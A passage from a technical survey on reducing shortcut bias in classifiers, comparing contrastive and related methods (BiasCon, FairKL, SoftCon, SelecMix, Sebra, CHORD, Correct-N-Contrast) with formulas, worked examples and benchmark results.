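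The denominator is the same as in SupCon and contains every other view in the batch. Samples that share both the anchor's class and its bias attribute are therefore in the denominator but are no longer positives, which makes them negatives. This includes even the second view of the anchor's own image.

The gradient has the same form as before, with $J(i)$ in place of $P(i)$:

$$-\frac{\partial L_i^{\text{BiasCon}}}{\partial z_i} = \frac{1}{\tau}\left[\sum_{j \in J(i)} \left(\frac{1}{|J(i)|} - \pi_{ij}\right) z_j \;-\; \sum_{a \in A(i) \setminus J(i)} \pi_{ia}\, z_a\right].$$

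In the earlier worked example, where the anchor was a cow on grass, the similarities and softmax shares stay the same, but the forces change:

| Samples | Effect of each under SupCon | Effect of each under BiasCon |
|---|---|---|
| 99 cows on grass | push of 0.00006 | push of 0.01006 |
| 1 cow on sand | pull of 0.009997 | pull of 0.999997 |
| 100 camels on sand | push of 0.000001 | push of 0.000001 |
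| 1 camel on grass | push of 0.0037 | push of 0.0037 |

The cow on sand is now the only positive, so its pull can have a weight of up to 1, compared with 1/100 under SupCon.

BiasCon also changes how the anchor moves at the start of training, when all similarities are about equal. In the earlier example, where the representation has one coordinate for the animal and one for the background, SupCon moves the anchor in the direction (1.005, 0.985), toward "cow" and almost as strongly toward "grass". BiasCon moves it just as strongly toward "cow", but its direction is (1.005, −0.995), so the background coordinate moves toward "sand" and counteracts the shortcut.

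On Biased MNIST, pushing apart samples that share both class and bias works considerably better than merely not pulling them together. In the appendix to their paper, Hong and Yang tested a version of the loss that leaves these samples out of the denominator. With 99.9% bias-aligned images, it reached 81.2% accuracy, compared with 94.5% for BiasCon. At 99%, the figures were 85.9% and 97.7%. Other methods push these samples away less strongly. Correct-N-Contrast, from Zhang and colleagues, takes its negatives only from other classes, and SpurCon keeps samples with the same class and bias as positives, with a lower weight.

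### What holds the class together

A drawback of this loss is that it pushes samples of the same class apart. In the table, each cow on grass pushes the anchor 2.7 times as hard as the camel on grass does. Barbano and colleagues object that BiasCon separates the negatives only from the different-bias positives, not from the same-bias ones. The loss therefore does not require a cow on grass to be closer to another cow on grass than to a camel.

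A tight class doesn't give the lowest possible loss either. If all the cows in the example were at one point and all the camels at the opposite one, the anchor's loss would be $\log 100 \approx 4.6$. If the cows on grass instead spread out around the cow on sand, with a similarity of 0.5 to it and 0.25 to one another, while the camels stay far away, the loss falls to about 2.2. Hong and Yang show that as the temperature approaches zero, BiasCon penalizes a same-bias classmate only if it is closer to the anchor than the different-bias positive is. At ordinary temperatures, it also penalizes same-bias classmates that are farther away than that.

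Hong and Yang's answer is to train with cross-entropy at the same time:

$$L = w\,L_{\text{CE}} + L_{\text{BiasCon}}.$$

Cross-entropy requires every cow to score higher as a cow than as a camel, whatever it is standing on, so it separates cows on grass from camels, which the contrastive term alone does not do. Barbano and colleagues acknowledge that this is probably why the loss includes cross-entropy. Their objection is therefore correct for the contrastive term alone but not for the full loss.

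Joint training gave higher accuracy than training in two stages. In the two-stage version, Hong and Yang trained the encoder with BiasCon alone and then fitted a classifier to the frozen representations, as Khosla and colleagues do with SupCon. On Biased MNIST with 99.9% bias-aligned images, accuracy was 94.5% with joint training and 85.4% with two stages. With 90% bias-aligned images, a much weaker bias, the accuracies were 98.9% and 93.7%, respectively.

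Cross-entropy also encourages the network to learn the shortcut to some extent, since using the background can lower this loss. Hong and Yang set $w$ to only 0.01 in all their experiments with BiasCon and ordinary cross-entropy.

### Making sure that batches contain positives

A loss that relies on different-bias classmates needs them in the batch. Hong and Yang therefore draw a separate batch for BiasCon, in which they choose image $i$ with a probability proportional to

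$$Q(i) = \min\left(\frac{1}{p(b_i \mid y_i)},\; \gamma \cdot \min_{y,b} \frac{1}{p(b \mid y)}\right).$$

Here $p(b_i \mid y_i)$ is the share of images in class $y_i$ that have bias attribute $b_i$, and $\gamma$ caps how much more often a rare image can appear than the most common kind. The cross-entropy still uses an ordinary batch.

If 95% of cows are on grass, then without the cap a cow on sand would appear 19 times as often as a cow on grass. With $\gamma = 10$, it appears 10 times as often. On Biased MNIST with 99.9% bias-aligned images, any particular wrong colour is so rare that the ratio would be about 9,000, so the cap has a large effect. Oversampling with $\gamma = 10$, the setting for this dataset, raises the share of bias-conflicting images in the BiasCon batch from 0.1% to about 1%. Because the batch has 64 images of ten digits, a bias-aligned image has at least one positive for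 BiasCon to pull it toward in about 6% of the batches it appears in, compared with 0.6% without oversampling.

When the same few images are repeated, the network may learn features that suit only those images. To counter this, Hong and Yang use two randomly altered views of each image in the BiasCon batch. For the digits, they rotate the image by up to 20 degrees and vary its brightness, contrast and saturation. Without these views, oversampling raised accuracy at 99.9% from 86.6% to 89.4% but lowered it at 99.7% from 95.4% to 93.8%. With them, BiasCon reached 94.5% and 97.0%.

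### Correcting the class scores instead

Hong and Yang also propose a companion loss, BiasBal, that uses bias labels without comparing samples. If $\eta_y$ is the network's score for class $y$, the loss for a sample with bias attribute $b$ is

$$L_{\text{BiasBal}} = -\log \frac{\exp\big(\eta_y + \log p(y \mid b)\big)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\big(\eta_{y'} + \log p(y' \mid b)\big)}.$$

During training, the added terms provide all the information about the class that the bias attribute contains. On grass, where 95% of the animals are cows, they raise the score for "cow" by $\log 0.95 - \log 0.05 \approx 2.9$ relative to the score for "camel". The average loss is therefore 0.199 before the network has learned anything, which is the value that the network in the first section reached by learning the background. Learning the background can't lower the loss further, so the network has to learn about the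 animal to reduce it. At test time, Hong and Yang use the scores without the added terms.

BiasBal can replace cross-entropy in the BiasCon objective. In that combination, Hong and Yang give both losses a weight of 1.

### Results on digits and faces

Hong and Yang's largest gains are on Biased MNIST. With 99.9% bias-aligned images, they report accuracies of 11.8% for cross-entropy, 59.5% for EnD, 76.8% for BiasBal and 94.5% for BiasCon. Combining BiasCon and BiasBal gave 94.0%, so adding BiasBal did not help at this level. At 99%, the same methods ranged from 90.8% for cross-entropy to 98.1% for the combination.

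The differences are smaller on photographs of faces. The next table gives unbiased accuracy, then accuracy on bias-conflicting samples. Two tasks use CelebA, and the other two use UTKFace, a collection of faces labelled with age, gender and race. Hong and Yang removed images from UTKFace to create a strong correlation. "Separate classifiers" is an older method that trains one output layer for each value of the bias attribute and combines the layers at test time.

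| Task and bias attribute | Cross-entropy | EnD | Separate classifiers | BiasCon | BiasBal | BiasCon and BiasBal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA: blond hair, gender | 79.0 / 59.0 | 86.9 / 76.4 | 90.9 / 86.3 | 90.0 / 85.1 | 91.1 / 87.4 | 91.4 / 87.2 |
| CelebA: heavy make-up, gender | 76.0 / 55.2 | 74.8 / 53.3 | 74.3 / 53.8 | 77.5 / 61.3 | 76.0 / 57.5 | 78.6 / 63.5 |
| UTKFace: gender, race | 87.4 / 79.1 | 88.4 / 81.6 | 88.9 / 89.1 | 90.3 / 88.8 | 90.4 / 89.9 | 91.0 / 89.2 |
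| UTKFace: gender, age | 72.3 / 46.5 | 73.2 / 47.9 | 75.6 / 60.0 | 75.7 / 61.7 | 78.8 / 76.7 | 79.1 / 71.7 |

BiasCon improved on both cross-entropy and EnD in every row. On blond hair, the separate classifiers did slightly better than BiasCon, although Hong and Yang write that BiasCon and BiasBal both beat earlier methods on CelebA by a large margin. BiasBal matched or beat BiasCon on three of the four tasks, so much of the benefit on faces seems to come from having bias labels rather than from the contrastive form of the loss.

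The make-up results are less certain than the others. The training data contain only 163 men with heavy make-up, and the combined method's accuracy on bias-conflicting samples has a standard error of 3.7 points. The blond-hair task differs from the usual CelebA benchmark. Hong and Yang removed all but 1,558 of the women who are not blond, so that each hair colour would go with one gender. Their figures are therefore not comparable with those of Tartaglione and colleagues, who kept all the training images and reported an unbiased accuracy of 91.2% for EnD.

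Some bias remains after training with BiasCon. On UTKFace with age as the bias attribute, Hong and Yang compared how often the network predicted a given gender for adults and for children of the same actual gender. The two rates differed by 53.8 percentage points with cross-entropy and 29.3 with BiasCon.

### A re-run that reached 15%

Barbano and colleagues ran BiasCon with cross-entropy again on Biased MNIST, without the colour changes and without oversampling. With 99.9% bias-aligned images, their network reached 15.1%, barely more than the 11.8% for cross-entropy alone. But Hong and Yang had run a similar test themselves, removing the altered views and the oversampling, with a very different result:

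| BiasCon with cross-entropy | 99.9% bias-aligned | 99.7% | 99.5% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and Yang, full procedure | 94.5% | 97.0% | 97.4% | 97.7% |
| Hong and Yang, neither addition | 86.6% | 95.4% | 96.2% | 97.6% |
| Barbano and colleagues, neither addition | 15.1% | 90.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |

At 99.5% and 99%, the two groups' results are almost identical, which suggests that Barbano and colleagues implemented the loss correctly. The results differ at the most extreme setting, where an ordinary batch rarely contains a positive for a bias-aligned image, so most of the training comes from cross-entropy and the network can learn to classify by colour. This would explain why Barbano and colleagues' result is close to that of cross-entropy alone, but not why Hong and Yang's network reached 86.6% with equally rare positives.

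The two experiments must therefore differ in some other way. Barbano and colleagues generally used batches of 256 images and a temperature of 0.1, while Hong and Yang used 128 and 0.07. Hong and Yang also kept the version of the network that did best on a validation set with random colours, which can make a large difference if accuracy fluctuates during training. No one has isolated any of these differences as the cause.

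The re-run of BiasCon with BiasBal is just as puzzling. It reached 30.3%, with a spread of 11 points between runs, while Hong and Yang's BiasBal alone reached 76.8% without oversampling or colour changes. Either the contrastive term did harm when it had too few positives, or the training set-up was worse for both losses.

The 15% result shows that BiasCon can fail almost completely when bias-conflicting samples are very rare. It does not show that the loss works only because of oversampling and colour changes, and it is a poor basis for ranking BiasCon against other losses.

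Because disagreements like this are common, Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues (2025) built *VB-Mitigator*, a shared code base for comparing debiasing methods under one protocol. They argue that scattered implementations and inconsistent evaluation make it hard to judge which methods work. Its 12 methods include EnD, BiasBal and SoftCon (a variant of BiasCon for data without bias labels), but not BiasCon itself.

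### FairKL: matching distances

Barbano and colleagues derive their own method, FairKL, from their definition of bias. Ideally, all positives would be equally far from the anchor. Because that condition is very strict, FairKL requires only that the anchor's distances to same-bias positives and to different-bias positives have similar distributions.

Let $\mu_b$ and $\sigma_b^2$ be the mean and variance of the distances from the anchor to its same-bias positives, and $\mu_{b'}$ and $\sigma_{b'}^2$ those for its different-bias positives. If both sets of distances follow a normal distribution, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another, is

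$$R_{\text{FairKL}} = \frac{(\mu_b - \mu_{b'})^2}{2\,\sigma_{b'}^2} + \frac{r - 1 - \log r}{2}, \qquad \text{where } r = \sigma_b^2/\sigma_{b'}^2.$$

It is zero when the means and variances match. The same formula applies to the negatives. The full objective adds this penalty to the contrastive loss ε-SupInfoNCE:

$$L = \alpha\, L_{\varepsilon\text{-SupInfoNCE}} + \lambda\, R_{\text{FairKL}}.$$

FairKL alone can be minimized by moving the cow on sand closer to the anchor or by moving the cows on grass away, as long as the distances match. The contrastive loss pulls all the cows toward the anchor and pushes the camels away. Unlike BiasCon, it keeps samples that share both the anchor's class and its bias as positives.

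The formula divides by zero when an anchor has only one different-bias positive, as in the worked example, because $\sigma_{b'}^2$ is then zero. Barbano and colleagues mention a simpler penalty that avoids this, $(\mu_b - \mu_{b'})^2 + (\sigma_b - \sigma_{b'})^2$.

The penalty includes the variance because the background can affect the distances without changing their mean. Suppose that all the cows on grass are at a distance of 2 from the anchor, while half of the cows on sand are at a distance of 1 and the other half at 3. Both groups have a mean distance of 2, so a penalty on the means alone would be zero, even though the cows on sand at a distance of 3 may be among the camels. The standard deviations are 0 and 1, so a penalty that also compares them would not be zero.

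Barbano and colleagues show that EnD can leave this kind of bias in place because it compares only average similarities. EnD's loss also keeps falling as samples of the same class with different biases become more similar and samples with the same bias become less similar, even after the two averages match. FairKL's penalty grows again if the network goes past that point.

In practice, matching only the means gives much of FairKL's benefit. On the face dataset BFFHQ, Barbano and colleagues measured 54.8% without a debiasing term, 60.6% when matching only the means, and 63.7% with full FairKL. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, full FairKL was 0.5 to 1.5 points better than matching only the means, a difference that is within the variation between runs at some levels of bias.

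On Biased MNIST with 99.9% bias-aligned images, FairKL raised accuracy from 33.2% to 90.5% with ε-SupInfoNCE, and from 24.4% to 89.5% with SupCon and a margin. With cross-entropy instead of a contrastive loss, it reached 79.9%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the FairKL penalty, and the choice between the two contrastive losses makes little difference when the penalty is used. These networks were trained without oversampling or colour changes. FairKL's accuracy is 75 points higher than that of the re-run of BiasCon, but only four points higher than that of Hong and Yang's own simplified version.

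FairKL also depends heavily on its settings. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and no margin, accuracy at 99.9% bias was 89.6% for $\alpha = 0.01$ and 31.6% for $\alpha = 0.1$. When the bias is this strong, the part of the objective that the model can lower by using the shortcut needs a small weight, as the cross-entropy term does in BiasCon.

Bias labels help less on harder images. When 0.5% of the training images in Corrupted CIFAR-10 were bias-conflicting, FairKL with ε-SupInfoNCE reached 33.3% accuracy. Published figures for other methods were 23.1% for ordinary training, 19.4% for EnD and 28.6% for Learning from Failure, which trains without bias labels. When 5% of the images were bias-conflicting, FairKL reached 50.7% and Learning from Failure 50.3%.

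## How are bias-conflicting samples found without bias labels?

EnD, BiasCon and FairKL all need bias labels, such as whether a cow is standing on grass or sand. Without these labels, a method has to estimate which samples are bias-conflicting and use those estimates to train the final model. Nearly all such methods assume that a network learns the bias attribute earlier or more easily than the features that define the class. If this is true, a network that has learned little except the bias attribute, called a bias-capturing model, will classify most bias-aligned samples correctly and most bias-conflicting ones incorrectly, so its errors help identify the bias-conflicting samples.

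The assumption can be false. Hwang and colleagues, who rely on it, warn that it is unclear how to tell in advance whether it holds for a dataset. If it doesn't, they write, their method could make a network depend more on the bias attribute. Their main benchmarks satisfy the assumption by construction.

### The errors of a barely trained network

Just Train Twice uses the simplest procedure, collecting the training samples that a briefly trained ERM network misclassifies. The training has to be short because a large network eventually memorizes the bias-conflicting samples, as the Waterbirds network in the first section did, and then there are no errors to collect. Strong regularization or a very small network can also prevent memorization.

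A method can score each sample as $1 - p_y$ instead of counting errors, where $p_y$ is the probability that the bias-capturing model assigns to the correct class. It then treats samples that score above a chosen threshold as bias-conflicting.

Precision and recall measure how good the guesses are. Precision is the share of selected samples that are bias-conflicting, and recall is the share of all bias-conflicting samples that the method selects. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 1% bias-conflicting images, Park and colleagues measured a precision of 19.7% and a recall of 79.5% for an early-stopped ERM network. The training set has 50,000 images, so the method selected about 400 of the 500 bias-conflicting images and about 1,600 bias-aligned ones. An early network misclassifies many images because they are difficult, and the errors alone don't show whether an image is difficult or bias-conflicting.

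### Generalized cross-entropy

Another way to get a bias-capturing model is to change the loss so that the network concentrates on samples it already classifies well. Learning from Failure does this with the generalized cross-entropy (GCE):

$$L_{\text{GCE}} = \frac{1 - p_y^{\,q}}{q}, \qquad 0 < q \le 1.$$

As $q$ approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary cross-entropy. For larger values of $q$, the gradient equals that of the cross-entropy multiplied by $p_y^{\,q}$, so a sample counts for less if the network gives its correct class a low probability. With $q = 0.7$, the value that Hwang and colleagues use, the gradients on the score of the correct class have these sizes:

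| Probability of the correct class | Cross-entropy | Factor $p_y^{0.7}$ | GCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.965 | 0.048 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.616 | 0.308 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.123 | 0.117 |

The effect is large in the cow and camel example from the first section, which has 950 bias-aligned and 50 bias-conflicting photographs. Suppose a network predicts the animal from the background alone, with 95% confidence. Under cross-entropy, the gradients of the bias-aligned photographs add up to 47.5, and so do those of the bias-conflicting ones. Under GCE, the totals are 45.8 and 5.8, so the bias-aligned photographs dominate and make the network still more confident in the background. If it could use only the background, its confidence would rise above 99.99%, even when it misclassified a cow on sand as a camel.

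Park and colleagues train a bias-capturing model with GCE and treat the training samples it misclassifies as bias-conflicting. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, this raised precision from 19.7% to 86.0%, while recall fell from 79.5% to 74.9%. On the face dataset BFFHQ, precision rose only from 20.2% to 30.6% and recall from 28.4% to 31.3%, so the GCE model still missed more than two-thirds of the bias-conflicting faces.

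### Averaging the scores over training

The loss is less useful for finding bias-conflicting samples if the network memorizes them before the scores are computed. In *Delving into Identify-Emphasize Paradigm for Combating Unknown Bias*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023) compute the scores after every epoch (a full pass through the training data) and average them, so they don't have to choose the right moment. A bias-conflicting sample that the network memorizes halfway through training still gets a fairly high average because its early scores were high.

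They also try to prevent memorization by training two networks side by side, which differ only in their random starting weights. For each sample, they check whether each network gives the correct class a probability above a threshold:

- If both networks do, the sample is probably bias-aligned, and both train on it as usual.
- If neither does, the sample may be bias-conflicting, and both ignore it.
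- If only one does, that network may have memorized the sample, so a training step in the opposite direction makes it forget.

Zhao and colleagues used average precision, which summarizes precision over all levels of recall, to compare several ways of scoring samples. It is 100% if every bias-conflicting sample scores higher than every bias-aligned one. Random scores would give about 2% on their Colored MNIST data and 1% on their version of CelebA, because those are the shares of bias-conflicting samples in the two datasets.

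| Source of the scores | Colored MNIST | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 27.0% | 13.3% |
| ERM, stopped early | 45.6% | 47.9% |
| ERM, averaged over epochs | 53.8% | 46.5% |
| GCE | 37.0% | 27.8% |
| GCE, averaged over epochs | 89.3% | 52.1% |
| One network trained only on confident samples, averaged | 95.0% | 61.5% |
| Two networks, averaged | 98.8% | 67.6% |

Early stopping beat GCE in this comparison, whereas Park and colleagues found GCE far more precise. The datasets differ, and they describe their usual mining procedure as tailored to each dataset. When samples are scored probably matters too, because averaging over epochs more than doubled GCE's average precision on Colored MNIST.

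Realistic images remain difficult even for the best method in the table. With a score threshold of 0.8, its precision and recall were 99.9% and 84.8% on Colored MNIST, 77.7% and 65.2% on Waterbirds, and 79.1% and 50.0% on CelebA, where it missed half of the bias-conflicting faces.

### Clustering the representations

Clustering uses the positions of samples in representation space instead of a network's errors. GEORGE, a method by Sohoni and colleagues, trains an ERM network, divides the representations of each class into clusters and treats each cluster as a group. It then trains a second network with Group DRO on these groups. Cows on grass and cows on sand end up in separate clusters if the first network represents them differently enough.

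GEORGE barely improved on ERM in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. On Colored MNIST with 99.5% bias-aligned images, unbiased accuracy was 46.4% with GEORGE and 45.4% with ERM. On Waterbirds, it was 79.3% with GEORGE and 77.1% with ERM. They attribute the small gains to overfitting, which made the clusters inaccurate.

### SoftCon: weighting pairs by their distance

A method that sorts samples into bias-aligned and bias-conflicting ones discards information about how different two samples are. SoftCon, the variant of BiasCon by Hong and Yang, uses the distances directly. Let $w_i$ be the representation of sample $i$ in a bias-capturing model, and let

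$$d_{ip} = 1 - \frac{w_i^\top w_p}{\lVert w_i\rVert\,\lVert w_p\rVert}$$

be the cosine distance between two samples in that model. With $\pi_{ip}$ as the softmax share from the second section, computed in the network that SoftCon trains, the loss for an anchor is

$$L_i^{\text{SoftCon}} = -\frac{1}{C(i)}\sum_{p \in P(i)} d_{ip}\,\log \pi_{ip}, \qquad C(i) = \sum_{p \in P(i)} d_{ip}.$$

All same-class samples are positives, as in SupCon, but a positive gets more weight the less its bias resembles the anchor's. SupCon and BiasCon are the two extremes. If all the distances computed by the bias-capturing model are equal, every positive gets the weight $1/|P(i)|$ and the loss is SupCon. If the distance is 0 for every same-bias pair and 1 for every different-bias pair, the loss is BiasCon.

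In the worked example with 99 cows on grass and one on sand, suppose the distance from the anchor is 0.02 for each cow on grass and 1 for the cow on sand. Then $C(i) = 2.98$, and the cow on sand pulls the anchor with a weight of about 0.34, compared with 0.01 under SupCon and 1 under BiasCon. Each cow on grass has a weight of 0.0067 in the sum, which is less than its softmax share of 0.01006, so it pushes the anchor away slightly.

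For SoftCon, Hong and Yang build a bias-capturing model that can detect little except the bias, so the method does not depend on the order in which a network learns features. For Biased MNIST, they use a network with filters one pixel wide, which can detect colours but not shapes. For photographs, they use BagNet, which uses only small patches of the image and therefore relies on texture. They also draw samples more often if those samples lie far from the rest of their class in the bias-capturing model's feature space, so that batches contain more useful positives.

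The next table gives unbiased accuracy on Biased MNIST. ReBias is an earlier method that uses the same kind of bias-capturing model.

| Method | 99.9% bias-aligned | 99.7% | 99.5% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 11.8% | 57.2% | 74.5% | 88.9% |
| ReBias | 26.5% | 65.8% | 75.4% | 88.4% |
| Learning from Failure | 15.3% | 63.7% | 90.3% | 95.1% |
| SoftCon | 65.0% | 88.6% | 93.1% | 95.2% |

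At 99.9%, BiasCon reached 94.5% accuracy with real bias labels, 29.5 points more than SoftCon. The comparison somewhat favours BiasCon, because Hong and Yang chose its best epoch on an unbiased validation set but reported SoftCon's accuracy at the end of training. At 99%, SoftCon had no real advantage over Learning from Failure, which can be used without knowing what kind of bias to look for.

On a set of ImageNet photographs in nine broad classes, the gains were small. SoftCon raised average accuracy across texture groups from 92.7% to 94.1%. On ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that ordinary networks tend to misclassify, it raised accuracy from 30.5% to 34.1%.

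The main limitation is that someone must know the kind of bias to design the bias-capturing model. A network that detects only texture is of little use if the shortcut is a person's gender. Hong and Yang suggest that treating the features a network learns first as the bias could remove this requirement.

### SelecMix: a contrastive model that exaggerates the bias

Hwang and colleagues find bias-conflicting samples with a contrastive model. They trained networks with SupCon on Colored MNIST, Corrupted CIFAR-10 and BFFHQ and recorded the similarities between samples. Early in training, the representations clustered by bias attribute. Later, same-class pairs with different biases became more similar, and pairs from different classes with the same bias became less similar. A SupCon network can therefore serve as a bias-capturing model early in training, but it gets worse at capturing bias as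 it learns the classes.

To keep the clusters based on bias, they changed SupCon in the same way that GCE changes cross-entropy. Their generalized supervised contrastive loss is

$$L_i^{\text{GSC}} = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p \in P(i)} \hat{\pi}_{ip}^{\,q}\,\log \pi_{ip},$$

where $\hat{\pi}_{ip}$ has the same value as $\pi_{ip}$ but counts as a constant in the gradient. SoftCon gives more weight to pairs with different biases, whereas this loss gives more weight to pairs that are already close. In the worked example, with $q = 0.7$ and a temperature of 0.1, the term for each cow on grass has 270 times the weight of the term for the cow on sand. At the temperature of 0.2 that Hwang and colleagues use, the ratio would be 16. The model thus mostly ignores the very pairs that would teach it to recognize cows on any background.

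SelecMix uses this model to choose pairs of training images and blends them into new ones. For each image in a batch, it looks for either the least similar image of the same class or the most similar image of another class. For a cow on grass, these would be a cow on sand and a camel on grass. Both are bias-conflicting. The new image is a pixel-by-pixel average,

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1 - \lambda) x_k, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le \tfrac{1}{2},$$

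in which the chosen image $x_k$ has at least half the weight and supplies the label. The final classifier trains on these blends with ordinary cross-entropy, so SelecMix uses a contrastive loss only to find the bias.

| Dataset, 0.5% bias-conflicting | ERM | Learning from Failure | SelecMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 35.7% | 63.9% | 70.5% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 23.3% | 29.4% | 38.1% |
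| BFFHQ | 56.2% | 65.6% | 71.6% |

On Corrupted CIFAR-10, pairs from the contrastive model worked about as well as pairs based on the true bias labels. With 1% bias-conflicting images and Learning from Failure as the base method, accuracy was 43.7% with the contrastive model's pairs, 43.4% with the true-label pairs and 38.1% with pairs from a model trained with GCE. There is weaker evidence that the contrastive model captures the bias on BFFHQ, where a linear classifier on top of it predicted gender with only 59.1% accuracy, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

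The UTKFace results also give reason for caution. Learning from Failure did worse than ordinary training on all four tasks, by 6 to 11 points. SelecMix never did worse, but it improved accuracy by less than one point on three tasks and by 2.9 points on the fourth.

These methods train without bias labels, but their published accuracies often depend on using unbiased test data to choose the epoch. Hwang and colleagues follow earlier papers in reporting the best test accuracy each method reached during training. On the CelebA data of Zhao and colleagues, Learning from Failure had an unbiased accuracy of 84.4% at its best epoch and 61.0% at its last. ERM had 77.4% and 71.0%, so Learning from Failure would have done worse than ERM without a way to choose the epoch.

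### Sebra: ranking samples by how early the network learns them

Dividing samples into bias-aligned and bias-conflicting sets works poorly when the data contain several shortcuts. For example, a car may have the usual background for its class but an unusual object beside it. In *Sebra*, Kappiyath, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2025) therefore rank the samples of each class from the strongest bias signal to the weakest. They assume that samples with more spurious cues are easier to learn.

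Ordinary training does not produce a good ranking, because samples with an easy shortcut keep influencing the network after it has learned them. Sebra removes them. In each epoch, it does the following:

1. It finds the samples whose correct class now has a probability above a fixed threshold.
2. It adds these samples to the ranking and drops them from training.
3. It trains on the remaining samples, multiplying the gradient of each by $p_y^{1/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is a constant.

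The factor in the third step has the same form as the one in GCE, with $1/\beta$ in place of $q$. The main difference is that samples leave the training set once the network has learned them. Kappiyath and colleagues give an example in which most cows stand on grass in daylight and most camels stand in the desert at night. The network first learns the background. When the samples that fit this rule are gone, it learns the lighting, and then the animals.

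Sebra's ranking was tested on UrbanCars, where bias labels show which cars fit both shortcuts, only one or neither. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.85 for Sebra, 0.12 for a ranking from ordinary training and 0.40 for an older method that needs human supervision. Most of the improvement over ordinary training came from dropping the learned samples, which alone raised tau from 0.12 to 0.79.

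Sebra then uses the ranking to choose pairs for a contrastive loss. The positives for an anchor come from further down the ranking of its class, so they probably share fewer of its spurious cues. The negatives have the same class and rank as the anchor, so they probably share its cues. Like BiasCon, the loss pushes apart samples that share both class and bias, but unlike BiasCon, it has no negatives from other classes. Only the cross-entropy loss, which Sebra trains with at the same time, separates classes such as cows and camels.

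Sebra raised worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars from ERM's 33.2% to 73.8%, close to the 75.7% of Group DRO, which had labels for both shortcuts. Just Train Twice reached 33.3%. On a CelebA task in which age and gender both correlate with smiling, Sebra raised worst-group accuracy from 36.0% to 65.3%. Average accuracy on data with the training set's group proportions fell from 97.6% to 92.5% on UrbanCars and from 96.4% to 88.6% on CelebA.

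Sebra still needs a small validation set with bias labels for tuning. Like the error-based methods, it does not separate unusual samples from mislabelled ones. Kappiyath and colleagues found that mislabelled images and outliers appear at the same end of its ranking as bias-conflicting samples. They present this as a way to clean a dataset, but it also means the contrastive loss may use mislabelled images as positives.

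### CHORD: looking for the bias in several models

All these methods look for the bias in a network that learns from the biased labels. *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) proposes looking in other models too, because a bias that is hard to see in one representation may be obvious in another. Its method, CHORD, starts with an ERM network and adds several pretrained encoders, such as CLIP and DINO, a model trained on images without labels. All of them stay frozen.

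Each encoder proposes a way of dividing every class in two. If $\mu_k$ is the mean representation of class $k$, CHORD computes for each sample

$$d_i = \lVert z_i - \mu_{y_i}\rVert^2 - \min_{k \ne y_i} \lVert z_i - \mu_k\rVert^2.$$

A positive value means that the sample is closer to another class's mean than to its own class's mean, and CHORD calls such a sample an outlier. Being an outlier is still a kind of error, because a nearest-mean classifier would misclassify the sample.

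CHORD then tests each proposed division in the representation space of the ERM network. It learns one scaling factor for each coordinate so that the outliers and the other samples of a class move toward the midpoint between their means. If the division reflects the background, the scaling shrinks the coordinates that carry the background. A cow on sand that was closest to the camels should then be closest to the cows. CHORD keeps only the samples that return to their own class after scaling and were also outliers in the ERM network's own space.

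Finally, CHORD retrains the last layer of the ERM network on batches with equal numbers of these samples and typical ones. Only one encoder needs to identify a sample for it to count, but samples that several encoders identify generally appear more often. CHORD does not use a contrastive loss.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6% | 47.2% | 68.1% | 57.1% |
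| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| CHORD | 93.1% | 89.1% | 75.3% | 80.5% |
| Group DRO, with group labels | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

These are worst-group accuracies. MultiNLI is a dataset of sentence pairs in which negation words act as the shortcut. Of the methods Li and colleagues compared that don't use group labels, CHORD had the highest worst-group accuracy on all four datasets.

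On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 84.3% when only the ERM network proposed a division and 89.1% when the additional encoders did too. It fell to 75.3% when Li and colleagues replaced the divisions from the six pretrained encoders with random ones of the same size, so the test in the ERM network's space does not filter out all bad proposals.

CHORD also benefits from searching for bias-conflicting samples in the validation set, which it uses without group labels for every step after the initial ERM training. Sagawa and colleagues built the Waterbirds validation set with as many birds of each type on land as on water, so bias-conflicting images are far more common there than the 5% in the training set. Finding such samples would be harder with only a strongly biased dataset. Because the encoder stays frozen, CHORD can help only if the ERM network's representations already contain enough information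 about the class itself.

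## How does Correct-N-Contrast choose its positives and negatives?

Correct-N-Contrast (Zhang et al.) chooses pairs for a supervised contrastive loss much as BiasCon does, but it needs no bias labels for the training data. Instead, it uses an ERM network as its bias-capturing model, and the network's predictions can stand in for the bias attribute. For example, if a model that mostly uses backgrounds predicts "landbird", the bird is probably on land, whatever kind of bird it is.

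### Stage 1: a model that guesses the background

The first stage trains a regularized ERM model to predict the class. Zhang and colleagues trained it for 300 epochs with a strong penalty on large weights for Waterbirds, and stopped after two epochs for CivilComments. Among several candidates, they kept the model with the largest gap between average and worst-group accuracy on the validation set, because a more biased model is better at guessing the spurious attribute. This choice requires group labels for the validation set, and they also used those labels to tune the final network.

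The model's predictions can come directly from its class scores or from clustering. In the clustering version, Zhang and colleagues compress the representations of all training samples to two dimensions and divide them into as many clusters as there are classes. They then assign the class labels to the clusters in the way that best matches the true labels. All the main results use clustering, which matched the backgrounds in Waterbirds more closely than the class scores did.

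### Stage 2: contrastive training on selected pairs

The second stage trains a new network with the same architecture. For an anchor with class $y$ and ERM prediction $\hat{y}$, the algorithm does the following:

1. It draws $M$ positives that have the class $y$ but a prediction other than $\hat{y}$.
2. It draws $N$ negatives that have a class other than $y$ but the same prediction $\hat{y}$.
3. It computes a contrastive loss on these samples and a cross-entropy loss on the whole batch, and updates the network with a weighted sum of the two.

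The contrastive loss $L_{\text{con}}$ is SupCon, except that it compares the anchor only with the $M$ positives and $N$ negatives drawn for it. The full objective is

$$L = \lambda L_{\text{con}} + (1-\lambda) L_{\text{CE}},$$

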